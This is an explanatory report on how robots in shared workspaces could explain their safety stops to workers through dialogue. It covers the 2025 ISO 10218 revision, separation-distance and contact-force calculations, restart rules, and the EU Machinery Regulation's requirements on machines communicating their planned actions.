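# Explaining robots' safety decisions to human co-workers through dialogue

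## Why a worker needs to know what stopped the robot

Robots in factories, warehouses and building sites increasingly work in the same space as people, and they stop whenever a safety condition fails. Research on explaining these stops through dialogue aims to let people nearby ask the robot about them in ordinary language. *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A mobile robot with an arm is carrying a steel beam across a partly obstructed building site when a forklift crosses in front of it and blocks its sensors. The robot halts beside a worker, and a lamp shows "Safety Stop". The worker learns from the lamp that some safety condition has failed, but not which one, whether standing somewhere else would help, or what has to change before the beam moves again.

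An answer to those questions could keep the worker out of the beam's path, but a wrong or incomplete answer could lead the worker into it.

### Task software and safety functions

The building site in this example is a collaborative application, a robot installation designed for people and a moving robot to share a workspace. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the international robot safety standard ISO 10218 that covers complete installations, does not use the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be tested and approved as collaborative. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that an application includes the tool on the end of the arm, the workpiece, the task program and the intended use. The same arm poses different risks when handling a hot metal bolt than when handling a box of tissues. A safeguarded application does not need a fence, because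 laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead. The standard does not cover how robots on mobile platforms drive, so it applies to the beam carrier's arm but not its wheels.

Two kinds of software control such a robot. The task software decides what to do next, such as which beam to lift or which way to go. Safety functions are the parts of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, so they must meet a set level of reliability. In the design that Xu and colleagues describe, the task software proposes an action and the safety controller checks it against safety constraints, which are conditions that must hold for the robot to carry on, such as a minimum distance to a worker. If a constraint fails, the safety controller overrides the plan and picks a safer action.

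Manufacturers quantify the reliability of safety functions. *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a page in Doosan Robotics' manual, lists a dangerous failure rate of 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for one type of stop, or roughly one dangerous failure every 2.5 million hours. Xu and colleagues give no comparable figure for the dialogue software that would explain a stop.

The division also affects what a robot can explain. According to ISO, a safety function can be in the robot, in a separate protective device, or in both. On the Doosan Robotics machine, a protective device wired to a particular terminal can stop the arm. A simple signal on that terminal can report that the device has tripped, but may not indicate whether the cause was a person, a pallet or dirt on the lens. Dialogue software with access only to that signal could not determine the cause.

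### Stops, slowdowns and changes of mode

A robot may stop working for several reasons, and what it takes to get it moving again depends on the reason.

| Event | What brings it about | What the robot does | How normal motion returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | The safety system itself, for example when a scanner detects a person | Ceases motion but keeps its place in the program | By a person's command or, in some installations, automatically once the space is clear |
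| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | Ceases all hazardous functions | A person releases the button, then gives a separate command to start |
| Slowdown | A person comes within a set distance | Continues at a lower, monitored speed | Speed rises again as the person moves away |
| Change of mode | A person's selection or, in some designs, the robot's controller | Follows different rules of operation, with different protective measures | Another change of mode |

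The protective stop and the emergency stop serve different purposes. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires designers to treat the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. The 2025 standard accordingly requires the protective stop to be more reliable by default. According to a summary by the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, the protective stop must reach reliability level d and the emergency stop level c, on a scale that rises from a to e. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

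How the robot starts moving again matters most to a person standing nearby. Under the European Union regulation, releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine; it may only permit a restart. The regulation also allows a machine in automatic mode to restart after a stoppage without anyone's intervention, provided that this creates no hazardous situation. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, the motors keep their power during such a stoppage while the safety system monitors that the robot stands still. The robot may resume by itself once the system has established that nobody is in the space. The OPC Foundation, an industry standards body, uses a definition of a protective stop from ISO 10218, in which the robot retains its program logic so that it can restart easily.

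A worker cannot tell from a lamp that reads "Safety Stop" whether the robot will stay still until somebody presses a button or move as soon as a nearby forklift drives off.

A worker also needs to know when the robot changes mode. In automatic mode the robot follows its task program, and in manual mode a person controls it directly. OSHA warns that some of the safeguards that protect people in automatic mode may be inactive in manual mode, which is one reason for limiting the robot's speed in manual mode to 250 millimetres per second. A worker who misses the change may rely on safeguards that are no longer active. In the beam-carrying example the robot offers a change of mode in conversation, so the dialogue is used to control the robot as well as to explain its decisions.

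### What a worker may do without an explanation

The worker beside the halted beam can wait, which is usually the safest choice but may achieve nothing. *Collaborative Conversation in Safe Multimodal Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ferrari, Pupa and Secchi, 2024) describes a control method that multiplies the robot's speed by a factor between zero and one, depending on how close the person is and how both are moving. When the factor reaches zero, the robot stands still until the person moves away. A worker who does not know this may stand there waiting for it to start again. To prevent this, the system runs a simulation ahead of the real robot and triggers a warning when it predicts a long slowdown. Tasks took 23% less time and robot downtime fell by half, compared with an existing method. These productivity gains are a good reason for a factory to want a robot that talks, but they do not show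 whether anyone was safer.

Stepping closer to see what is wrong carries more risk, and how much depends on why the robot stopped. If the worker's approach triggered the stop, the robot should stay still as long as its sensors detect the worker. If the forklift blocked the sensors, the robot stopped because it could no longer monitor the area well enough. A worker who walks in then depends on sensing that is no longer reliable, and the beam may start to move when the forklift leaves.

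Restarting the robot by hand mainly endangers other people. The European Union regulation requires either that the person at the controls can make sure no one is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents starting while someone is there. Where neither is possible, the machine must give a warning first, and people must have time to get clear. OSHA lists time pressure among the sources of robot hazards, because people in a hurry to resume may skip startup steps or fail to notice where their colleagues are.

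The last option is to defeat the sensor that keeps stopping the robot, by covering it, moving it or switching it off. The European Union regulation requires protective devices that are not easy to bypass, presumably because some people try to bypass them. A worker can also undo a stop without meaning to. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot system was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor gave the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker.

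OSHA lists insufficient safeguarding, servicing in automatic mode and a failure to consider lockout (cutting and locking off the power before work begins) as possible causes. Lack of information is not on the list, and proper safeguards would have protected the worker even without an explanation. But the accident still matters for the design of explanations. If the worker had asked why the robot was standing still, a truthful answer that the reflector was dirty would have sent the worker straight to the reflector. The worker needed to hear that the robot would start by itself once the light beam returned.

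### Why, why not and what if

Xu and colleagues sort the questions a worker is likely to ask into three types. "Why did you stop?" is a question about cause. "Why didn't you continue lifting?" is a contrastive question, about why one thing happened instead of another. "What if I step back?" is a counterfactual question, about what would happen if something were different.

The system answers "why", "why not" and "what if" questions from a decision trace, the stored record of what the robot sensed, which constraints were active and what the robot did. For a "why" question, it looks up the constraint that triggered the stop, such as a worker coming within 1.5 metres. For a "why not" question, it works out which safety limit the other action would have broken. For a "what if" question, it changes the situation, for example by placing the worker a step further back, and reruns the safety check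 with the same limits.

A wrong answer to "why" leaves the worker with a false belief that may or may not matter later, but a wrong answer to "what if I walk past on the left?" is close to a permission, and the worker may act on it within seconds. Even a correct answer holds only for the situation the system evaluated, so it may be out of date if the forklift moves while the robot is still speaking.

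Dialogue lets a worker ask follow-up questions while the robot is stopped. Lamps and horns signal only that something has happened. OSHA groups them with signs and rope barriers as awareness devices, to be used alongside other safeguards. A status message on a screen can name a cause ("visibility low"), but the worker cannot ask it for more detail. A report written afterwards can be thorough and can help an investigator or the engineer who has to adjust the system, but it comes too late for the person standing next to the beam. According to Xu and colleagues, lamps, sounds and short messages seldom convey why the robot ruled out an alternative or what conditions would allow it to resume.

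Dialogue also has drawbacks. A spoken answer takes time and attention, and it may reach only the person who asked. The forklift driver, who also needs to know what the robot will do next, may not hear it. Everyone in view of a lamp can read it at a glance, even in a noisy hall. These are reasons to add dialogue to the existing signals rather than replace them.

### Faithful explanations and over-reliance

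A faithful explanation gives the reasons that actually produced the decision, but an unfaithful one may sound just as plausible. If a robot paused because of a forklift but told the worker "you came too close", the worker would probably believe it, step back, and wonder why the robot was still stopped. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a worker who is told that the forklift caused the stop, when they were standing too close, has no reason to move away.

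Xu and colleagues try to make explanations faithful by drawing them from the same record and constraints that governed the robot's behaviour, rather than having a separate program compose a justification afterwards. This rules out invented reasons, provided that the record is accurate and the wording matches it, but the reasons can still be wrong. If a sensor mistakes a hanging sheet of plastic for a person, "I stopped because a person is within 1.5 metres" faithfully reports a mistaken decision. A faithful explanation can also be incomplete. If two constraints are active and a worker hears about only one, they will expect the robot to behave differently once that one clears.

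Over-reliance means following or trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. A worker who has received twenty correct answers may act on the twenty-first without looking at the beam. Faithful answers don't prevent this and may even encourage it, because a long run of good answers builds the habit. Too little trust is also a problem, because someone who regards every stop as a nuisance has a motive to restart the robot carelessly or tamper with its sensors. Xu and colleagues argue that unexplained stops can lead people to trust a robot too much or too little. They have demonstrated their system only on a simulated sequence of events and have not yet tested it with users, so it is unclear whether the explanations would correct people's trust or merely increase it.

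### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of source provide evidence on whether explanations make shared work safer, have no effect or add a hazard. Standards and laws establish what robots must do and what manufacturers and employers must disclose, but they do not prove that following these rules prevents injuries. Formal models can prove that an answer follows from the stored record and the stated constraints, but not that the sensors recorded events accurately or that the worker understands the answer. Working prototypes show that a robot can produce explanations, and how quickly, in situations their builders chose.

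Surveys show what workers want to know, and experiments can measure what people understand and do after an explanation. Injuries are too rare to count in a laboratory, so experimenters must use substitutes such as reaction time, reported trust or the share of people who follow bad advice. Workplace and accident records cover real injuries, but they can hardly show what would have happened if the robot had explained itself. In hazard analysis, analysts ask in advance how an explanation could be wrong, late or misunderstood, and what harm could follow. This can uncover dangers that no accident has yet revealed, and the results can be used in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Only testing and experience at work can establish how often those dangers would arise in practice.

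## What the robot safety standards require

The robot safety standard ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself and mainly concerns manufacturers. Part 2 covers the finished installation and mainly concerns integrators, the companies that put installations together. Nelson Shea points out that it also applies to a factory that buys a robot arm and sets it up itself. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the British edition of Part 2, with identical text.

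### The 2025 revision

ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025, the first major revision since 2011. Part 1 grew from 50 to 95 pages and Part 2 from 72 to 223 (van der Hoeven, 2025, *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*). Much of the new text states explicitly what the old text only implied. Nelson Shea, who led the working group, says that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition.

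*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the old and new editions clause by clause. It lists new functions in Part 1, including a restart interlock, which keeps a stopped robot from starting again by itself, and limits on how long and how far a robot may move while stopping. Another is monitored standstill, in which the safety system checks that a robot with live motors stays still. An annex gives the event that triggers each function and the result it must have. This would be a good starting point for answering "why did you stop?", although somebody would have to put the engineers' terms into words a worker understands.

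Cybersecurity is new in both parts. Hartmann and colleagues explain that manufacturers and integrators must assess the threats, and if an attack could endanger people, they must add protection such as user authentication or encrypted communication. This affects dialogue software, which needs a connection to the robot's controller to find out why the robot stopped. A connection that lets the software read data but not send commands should be easier to protect from attack.

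The new edition also requires the control system to generate a checksum for safety-function settings such as speed limits. A checksum is a short code that changes whenever a setting changes. A dialogue program with its own copy of the settings could compare checksums to confirm that its copy is current before telling a worker how far away to stand.

In the United States, the standards body ANSI and the industry association A3 have adopted both parts as R15.06-2025. According to van der Hoeven, the American edition also discourages the word "cobot", and Canada's standards association was preparing to publish the same material as Z434.

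European countries must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027. In September 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts legal weight under the Machinery Directive, so European law presumes that a robot built to them meets the safety requirements they cover. That arrangement ends on 20 January 2027, when the new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive and the Commission's list of standards lapses.

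### How reliable a safety function must be

The 2011 edition generally required reliability level d for every safety function. The new edition sets a default for each function. The default is level d for the protective stop, the reduced speed limit of 250 millimetres per second, and the enabling function, which stops the robot when a person lets go of a switch or squeezes it too hard. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that a designer may depart from a default, but this requires a more thorough risk assessment and more paperwork. It describes the annex with these levels as advisory, but the contents list of Part 2 marks the annex as binding.

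Safety requirements are lower for very weak robots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Its safety functions need only level b. All other robots are Class II, and their safety functions need level d.

KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists three ways to meet the stricter requirement. Two prescribe how the control system must tolerate faults, and the third requires fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That is about one failure every 2.3 million hours, or 258 years of continuous running. The Doosan Robotics stop described earlier has a rate of 3.92 × 10⁻⁷, just under the limit.

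Software that only describes a stop is not a safety function, so these levels do not apply to it. An installation could meet the levels with a stop that fails dangerously once in centuries and software that gives a wrong answer about that stop one time in a hundred. A worker who knows the stop is dependable may assume the explanation is equally dependable.

### From four collaborative techniques to three

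According to the new definition quoted by IDEC, a maker of control components, a collaborative task is a part of the robot's sequence during which the robot application and a person are in the same safeguarded space. A collaborative application contains at least one such task.

ISO's earlier guidance on these applications was a separate technical specification from 2016, ISO/TS 15066. It described four techniques:

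- a monitored stop, in which the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space
- hand guiding, in which a person moves the robot by hand
- speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops to keep its distance
- power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch a person, but only gently

The 2025 edition absorbed most of the specification but lists only the last three as collaborative techniques. The monitored stop is now called monitored standstill and is a general safety function that any robot installation can use. This is partly a change in classification, since a robot that stands still whenever someone comes near is barely collaborating with them. Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a separate standard eventually.

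To answer a worker truthfully, a robot must track which technique is in use. For example, "I will stop before I reach you" is true under separation monitoring but false under force limiting, which is designed to allow contact. An installation may switch between techniques during a task, and Part 2 has a clause on these transitions.

### Calculating a safe distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must always be far enough away to stop before it reaches a person. The required distance, Sₚ, is a sum:

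Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z₁ + Z₂

Sₕ is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped. Sᵣ is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake, and Sₛ is how far it travels while braking. C, the intrusion allowance, is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z₁ and Z₂ allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. The calculation was in ISO/TS 15066 and is now in a binding annex of Part 2.

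Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, then the robot brakes at a constant rate for 0.3 seconds, and the allowances add up to 0.2 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel (Sₕ) | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel while reacting (Sᵣ) | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
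| Robot's travel while braking (Sₛ) | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Allowances (C + Z₁ + Z₂) | given | 0.20 |
| Required distance (Sₚ) | sum | 1.09 |

The braking distance has a factor of one half because the robot's average speed while braking evenly is half its starting speed.

More than half of the 1.09 metres allows for the person's movement, even if the person is standing still. Many systems assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) takes this value from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards, which also gives 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand. A worker standing still one metre away may therefore find "you are too close" baffling. A better answer would add that the robot has to allow for the worker suddenly walking towards it.

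The calculated distance depends heavily on the values used. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that a person in a small workspace moves at 0.8 metres per second and the robot at 0.3 metres per second. If the robot brakes evenly, these values give a distance of about 0.35 metres. At the usual walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the same robot would need 0.53 metres. Workers who move between installations therefore cannot rely on a single safe distance.

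Designers can also turn the sum around and calculate how fast the robot may move at a given distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual formula, which can be written as:

v = √(vₕ² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − vₕ

Here v is the robot's highest permitted speed towards the person, vₕ the person's speed, a the robot's braking rate, T the reaction time and d the current distance. C is now the sum of all the allowances. In the example above, the robot may move at up to 1.0 metres per second when the person is 1.09 metres away, but only 0.65 metres per second at 0.8 metres. At 0.36 metres it must stand still. The correct answer to "What if I step back?" therefore depends on how far the person steps back, because the robot may go a little faster with each step.

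Some installations use fixed zones, which are easier to explain. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, stops when the person enters the protective field, and returns to full speed once both are clear. If an integrator painted the two boundaries on the floor, workers could answer many of their own questions by looking at them.

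Standard separation monitoring can slow a robot a great deal, which gives the people beside it plenty to ask about. Parma and colleagues used recorded human movements to simulate 15,000 seconds of continuous work, a little over four hours. With the usual formula, the robot ran at an average of 15% of its programmed speed and finished 41 laps of its task. With a controller that predicted the person's movement and let the robot swerve around them, it finished 994 laps.

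Parma and colleagues warn that a robot that swerves far from its planned path may confuse people nearby. Their preferred controller combines slowing down with small detours. In simulation, its average departure from the path was 63% smaller than that of a controller that swerved freely, and on a real arm it was about half as large. To explain a detour, the robot would have to describe a prediction ("I expected you to keep walking"), which a worker cannot check as easily as a distance.

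### Limits on contact

Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. Part 2 distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps part of the body against something, from transient contact, in which the robot bumps into a person who can move away. An annex gives limits of both kinds for 29 regions of the body. According to IBF Solutions, pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, such as those of a tool or workpiece, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces.

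The limits are in an advisory annex, but integrators must measure the forces and pressures in the finished installation. A rounded arm that is harmless by itself may exceed the limits when it holds sheet metal.

A limit on force also restricts the robot's speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) treats the body region as a spring and caps the energy that a collision may transfer to it. This gives a maximum speed of:

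v = F ÷ √(kμ), where μ = mᵣmₕ ÷ (mᵣ + mₕ)

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body region, and mᵣ and mₕ are the effective masses of the robot and the body region. For example, with a force limit of 200 newtons, a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, and effective masses of 10 kilograms for the robot and 2 kilograms for the body region, the robot could move at up to 0.69 metres per second. If a more sensitive region had half the force limit but the same stiffness and mass, the maximum speed would halve.

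A robot may therefore slow down because its next movement passes at face height instead of hip height, even if nobody has come closer. An explanation that mentioned only distance would be wrong. The worker would also need to know that the robot does not avoid all contact, because someone who expects it to stop before touching them may leave a hand where the robot can trap it.

### Starting again after a stop

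Both parts of the 2025 edition have a clause on restart interlocks and reset, and an annex on how to build them. A restart interlock keeps the robot stopped after the cause of a stop is cleared, until someone resets the safeguard and then gives a separate command to start. Ideally, that person resets the safeguard from outside the danger zone, with a full view of it. This guards against accidents like the dirty-reflector accident that OSHA describes.

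The person who resets the safeguard also checks for people the sensors may miss. A light curtain detects someone stepping through it but not someone already behind it, so Part 2 has separate clauses on unexpected restarts and on people trapped inside the safeguarded space.

Separation monitoring often lets a robot restart without a manual reset, so any explanation of a stop should include whether the robot needs a reset before it moves again, even if the worker asked only about the cause.

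Conversation should not replace the reset. A worker who replies "yes, go ahead" when a robot asks whether it may continue may not have looked behind the machine. Xu and colleagues propose changing modes by conversation, which raises a similar problem. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* says that the mode selector should lock in each position, for example with a key, or that another method such as an access code should restrict who can use certain functions. A spoken "yes" from whoever is nearby would presumably not be enough.

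### Where an explanation ranks

Hartmann and colleagues note that both parts now leave the general method of risk assessment to ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety. To reduce risk under ISO 12100, designers must first make the machine itself safer, then add safeguards against the remaining hazards, and finally inform users about whatever risk is left. ANSI lists the contents of Part 1 in the same order.

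For the beam carrier, safer design might mean a lower speed or a route that keeps the beam away from people. The safeguards would include the scanner and the protective stop. Signs, lamps, training and the instruction handbook come last. A spoken explanation belongs in this last group because it also gives people information.

The order reflects how much each measure depends on people. A slower beam hits less hard whatever anyone nearby is doing, and a working scanner protects a worker who is looking the other way. An explanation helps only if the worker hears it, understands it and acts on it. An integrator therefore cannot use the robot's ability to explain itself as a reason to leave out a scanner. Whether an explanation could ever count as a safeguard depends on the hazard analysis of the particular installation.

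### What workers must be told

Neither part of ISO 10218 has a clause on explaining to a worker why a robot stopped. The closest are the clauses on status indicators, signals and warning devices. Hartmann and colleagues report that the symbol annex in Part 1 has grown from two symbols to seven and now covers states such as "power off", "emergency stop" and "external control". These symbols show the robot's state but not its cause.

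The instruction handbook has to be much more detailed. For each safety function, Part 2 requires the integrator to state its purpose, reliability level, inputs and outputs, response time and settings. For separation monitoring, the handbook must also give the stopping distances and the number of people the system allows for. Developers of dialogue software could use this information to explain how an installation works in general, but they would need live data from the controller to say which function had just stopped the robot.

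ISO 10218 uses "operator" for the person who works with the robot and "user" for the organisation responsible for it, usually the employer. The "information for use", which includes the handbook, is addressed to the user. The employer is then responsible for passing it on through training and instructions, so the handbook itself may never reach the person working beside the robot.

ISO 10218 does not forbid explanations, so a manufacturer may add them as long as the safety functions still meet their requirements. The EU Machinery Regulation and IEEE 7001, a standard on transparency in autonomous systems, deal more directly with what a machine should record or disclose.

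### Robots that balance

Cutting the power is a reasonable way to stop a robot arm that has brakes and is bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot may fall over when it loses power. ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, noted that the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not cover such robots, even though some were already in use.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* shows why the separation distance is difficult to calculate for humanoids. The time a walking robot needs to stop depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride, so engineers have to use the longest time they have measured. Every extra half second of stopping time adds 0.8 metres to the distance if a person is approaching at walking speed, and the robot may also be walking towards the person. The paper describes established methods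 as adequate for assessing the sensors and the safety controller, but it does not claim a certified reliability level for the complete humanoid.

"I have stopped" is also ambiguous when a balancing robot says it. It may mean that the robot has stopped walking while its legs keep making small movements to hold it upright. A worker who thinks the robot is inert might lean on it or reach underneath.

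The new standard was still unpublished in late 2026. ISO's *Robotics — Part 1* was a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* had become a committee draft, which national standards bodies comment on before a wider vote. Work on adopting it as a German and European standard under the same number began in March 2026. The draft covers only the robots themselves, and a separate second part on complete installations is planned.

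The rules for the beam carrier's wheels are also incomplete, although it does not need to balance. ISO 10218 leaves out the travel hazards of other industrial mobile robots, and the ISO document that covers them is still a working draft. Until ISO completes it, an integrator has to assemble the safety requirements for a single machine from several documents. A worker who asks why the machine stopped may be asking about the arm, the wheels or both.

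## Laws and standards that ask machines to explain themselves

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets the health and safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they can sell a machine in the EU. Point 1.1.6(g) of its Annex III requires some machines to communicate their planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard, goes further and describes robots that answer questions about what they have just done and what they would do in other circumstances. ISO 10218 has no clause on telling a worker why a robot stopped.

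### What point 1.1.6(g) requires

The point applies "where relevant" to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy. The manufacturer must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately, for example in words or gestures, and to communicate its planned actions in a way operators can understand. The phrase about what the machine will do and why is only a bracketed example, so a manufacturer could argue that a robot complies if it announces its next movement without giving a reason.

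The requirement in point 1.1.6(g) is in a list of ergonomic principles meant to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. The list also includes avoiding a work rate set by the machine and monitoring that demands long concentration. A separate part of the annex covers control systems and says that a fault or a logic error must not lead to a hazardous situation. Point 1.1.6(g) has no such condition. It requires communication to be comprehensible but does not mention accuracy, so a robot that gave clear but false reasons might satisfy the wording.

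Other requirements could still cover a dangerous explanation. Manufacturers must assess the hazards of their machines, including those from foreseeable misuse, and must design control systems so that foreseeable human errors do not create hazardous situations. If a wrong answer could lead a worker into the path of the beam, the manufacturer would have to address that risk whether or not point 1.1.6(g) applied.

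The annex also limits manufacturers' obligations. A requirement applies only if the corresponding hazard exists, and a manufacturer that cannot fully meet an objective given the state of the art must come as close as possible. The second limit will become harder to invoke as more robots that can explain themselves reach the market.

The reference to planned actions seems to leave out "why did you stop?", which is about the past. But the requirement would clearly cover a robot telling the operator that it plans to move again once a forklift has passed. The duty to "respond to people adequately and appropriately" might also cover past stops, since silence is hardly an adequate response to a worker's question. The regulation does not apply yet, so no court has had to decide this.

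Only operators have to receive this information. For start-up warnings, the regulation refers instead to "exposed persons", who need time to leave the danger zone. The difference suggests that manufacturers do not have to give an explanation to a forklift driver who is not operating the robot.

Point 1.3.7 covers all machines that share space with people, whether or not they learn. Manufacturers must take measures against dangerous contact and against psychological stress from interacting with the machine, and must adapt those measures to how people and the machine work together. Explaining why the machine stopped could reduce that stress, but the point does not require it.

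### Which robots count as self-evolving

*Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) describes the treatment of robot autonomy and self-evolving behaviour as a central feature of the new EU regulation. Yet none of the 38 definitions in Article 3 covers "self-evolving behaviour".

The recitals, the explanatory statements at the start of an EU law, offer some help. Recital 12 describes machines that learn to perform new actions and become more autonomous. Recital 55 contrasts self-evolving systems with software that cannot learn and only carries out programmed functions, but it does so on the narrower question of when an independent body must assess safety software. If the same contrast holds for point 1.1.6(g), a robot with fixed rules does not have to communicate its plans.

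The certification company Intertek reads the term more broadly. According to its *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, the term may include a model that the manufacturer trained in advance, if the model adapts its behaviour during operation. Intertek has a commercial interest in a broad reading because it sells assessments, but the wording does not rule that reading out.

Official guidance has not settled the question. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four chapters were available by November 2026, on cybersecurity and control systems, seating, vibration and overhead power lines.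 None covers point 1.1.6, and the drafters had not agreed on the AI chapter. The guide will not be legally binding.

Point 1.1.6(g) may apply to the beam carrier, depending on its task software. Xu and colleagues describe a safety controller that applies fixed constraints, but the point covers self-evolving behaviour anywhere in the machine. It therefore probably applies if the task software learns better routes as it works, and probably does not if that software also follows fixed rules. Independent assessment is mandatory only where the self-evolving system uses machine learning to perform a safety function.

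The duty to explain therefore applies to the robots whose behaviour is hardest to explain, but may not apply to robots with fixed rules, whose decisions could be explained exactly. This is partly reasonable, because people can learn how a machine behaves if it never changes. But a worker on the first day of a job or a visiting forklift driver has not yet learned this.

### Changing settings and keeping records

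Point 1.2.1 limits what a worker may change by talking to a robot. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the operators nor the robot may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. For example, a worker who is tired of constant stops must not be able to persuade the robot to keep a shorter distance, and the robot must not shorten the distance itself because a hundred encounters were harmless.

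"What if" questions are compatible with this rule if the software tests only an imagined situation, as the system of Xu and colleagues does. Trying out a shorter distance on the live controller might not be. Point 1.1.9 adds that connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation, which would apply to a tablet or headset that workers use to question the robot.

The European Union also requires two kinds of record:

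| Record | Machines covered | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | All machines with such software | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy | One year after collection |

The decision data resemble the decision trace a robot needs to explain a stop. However, the manufacturer must enable both records "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and workers have no right to see them.

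It is unclear what "exclusively" restricts. It may limit only the purposes for which authorities can demand the records, leaving the manufacturer free to use the same data to answer workers' questions. On a stricter reading, the manufacturer would have to keep a separate record for the dialogue. The two records could then differ, so a worker might hear one reason for a stop and an inspector might later find another. A robot with fixed rules does not have to record its decisions, so the beam carrier's decision trace may be voluntary.

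### Starting and restarting

Under point 1.2.3, a machine may start only when someone deliberately operates a control device provided for that purpose. The same applies to restarting after a stoppage, "whatever the cause", and to any significant change in operating conditions. Provided that no hazardous situation results, a person may use a different device, and a machine in automatic mode is exempt.

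Robots that slow down and stop as people come and go depend on the exception for automatic mode, and the manufacturer has to show that an automatic restart is safe. An announcement such as "I will move when the forklift has left" would be a weak substitute for a sensor that detects the worker, because the regulation ranks protective measures in the same order as ISO 12100. This applies even though point 1.2.1 prohibits unexpected starts and a worker who had heard the announcement would expect the robot to move.

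Whether a microphone could qualify under the exception for other devices depends on the hazards of a spoken restart command.

### When the requirements take effect

The requirements apply from 20 January 2027, according to the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2025). Robots placed on the market before then under the old Machinery Directive may stay on sale and in use.

A factory might add dialogue software to one of these older robots. Under the regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the machine again. But a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain further safeguards. Adding software that only reads data and talks would often not count as a substantial modification, even though a wrong answer could endanger someone.

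Four industry associations asked to postpone independent assessment of self-evolving safety systems by at least 24 months, and the cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that independent assessment is crucial for the safety of machines that rely on AI for protection. By March 2026 the associations had dropped their request to delay independent assessment, without giving a reason. In April, the European Commission did not foresee a delay for cybersecurity either, according to draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

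The new regulation will apply to manufacturers before all the standards meant to help them meet it are ready. The Commission was reviewing about 670 existing machinery standards for use under the regulation and planned to attach restrictions where they did not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A manufacturer who follows an older robot standard may therefore have to find another way to show that a self-evolving robot communicates its plans adequately.

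### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that serve as safety components in machinery. A robot's AI system for detecting people could therefore have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. The AI Act still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk, but most of its obligations no longer apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

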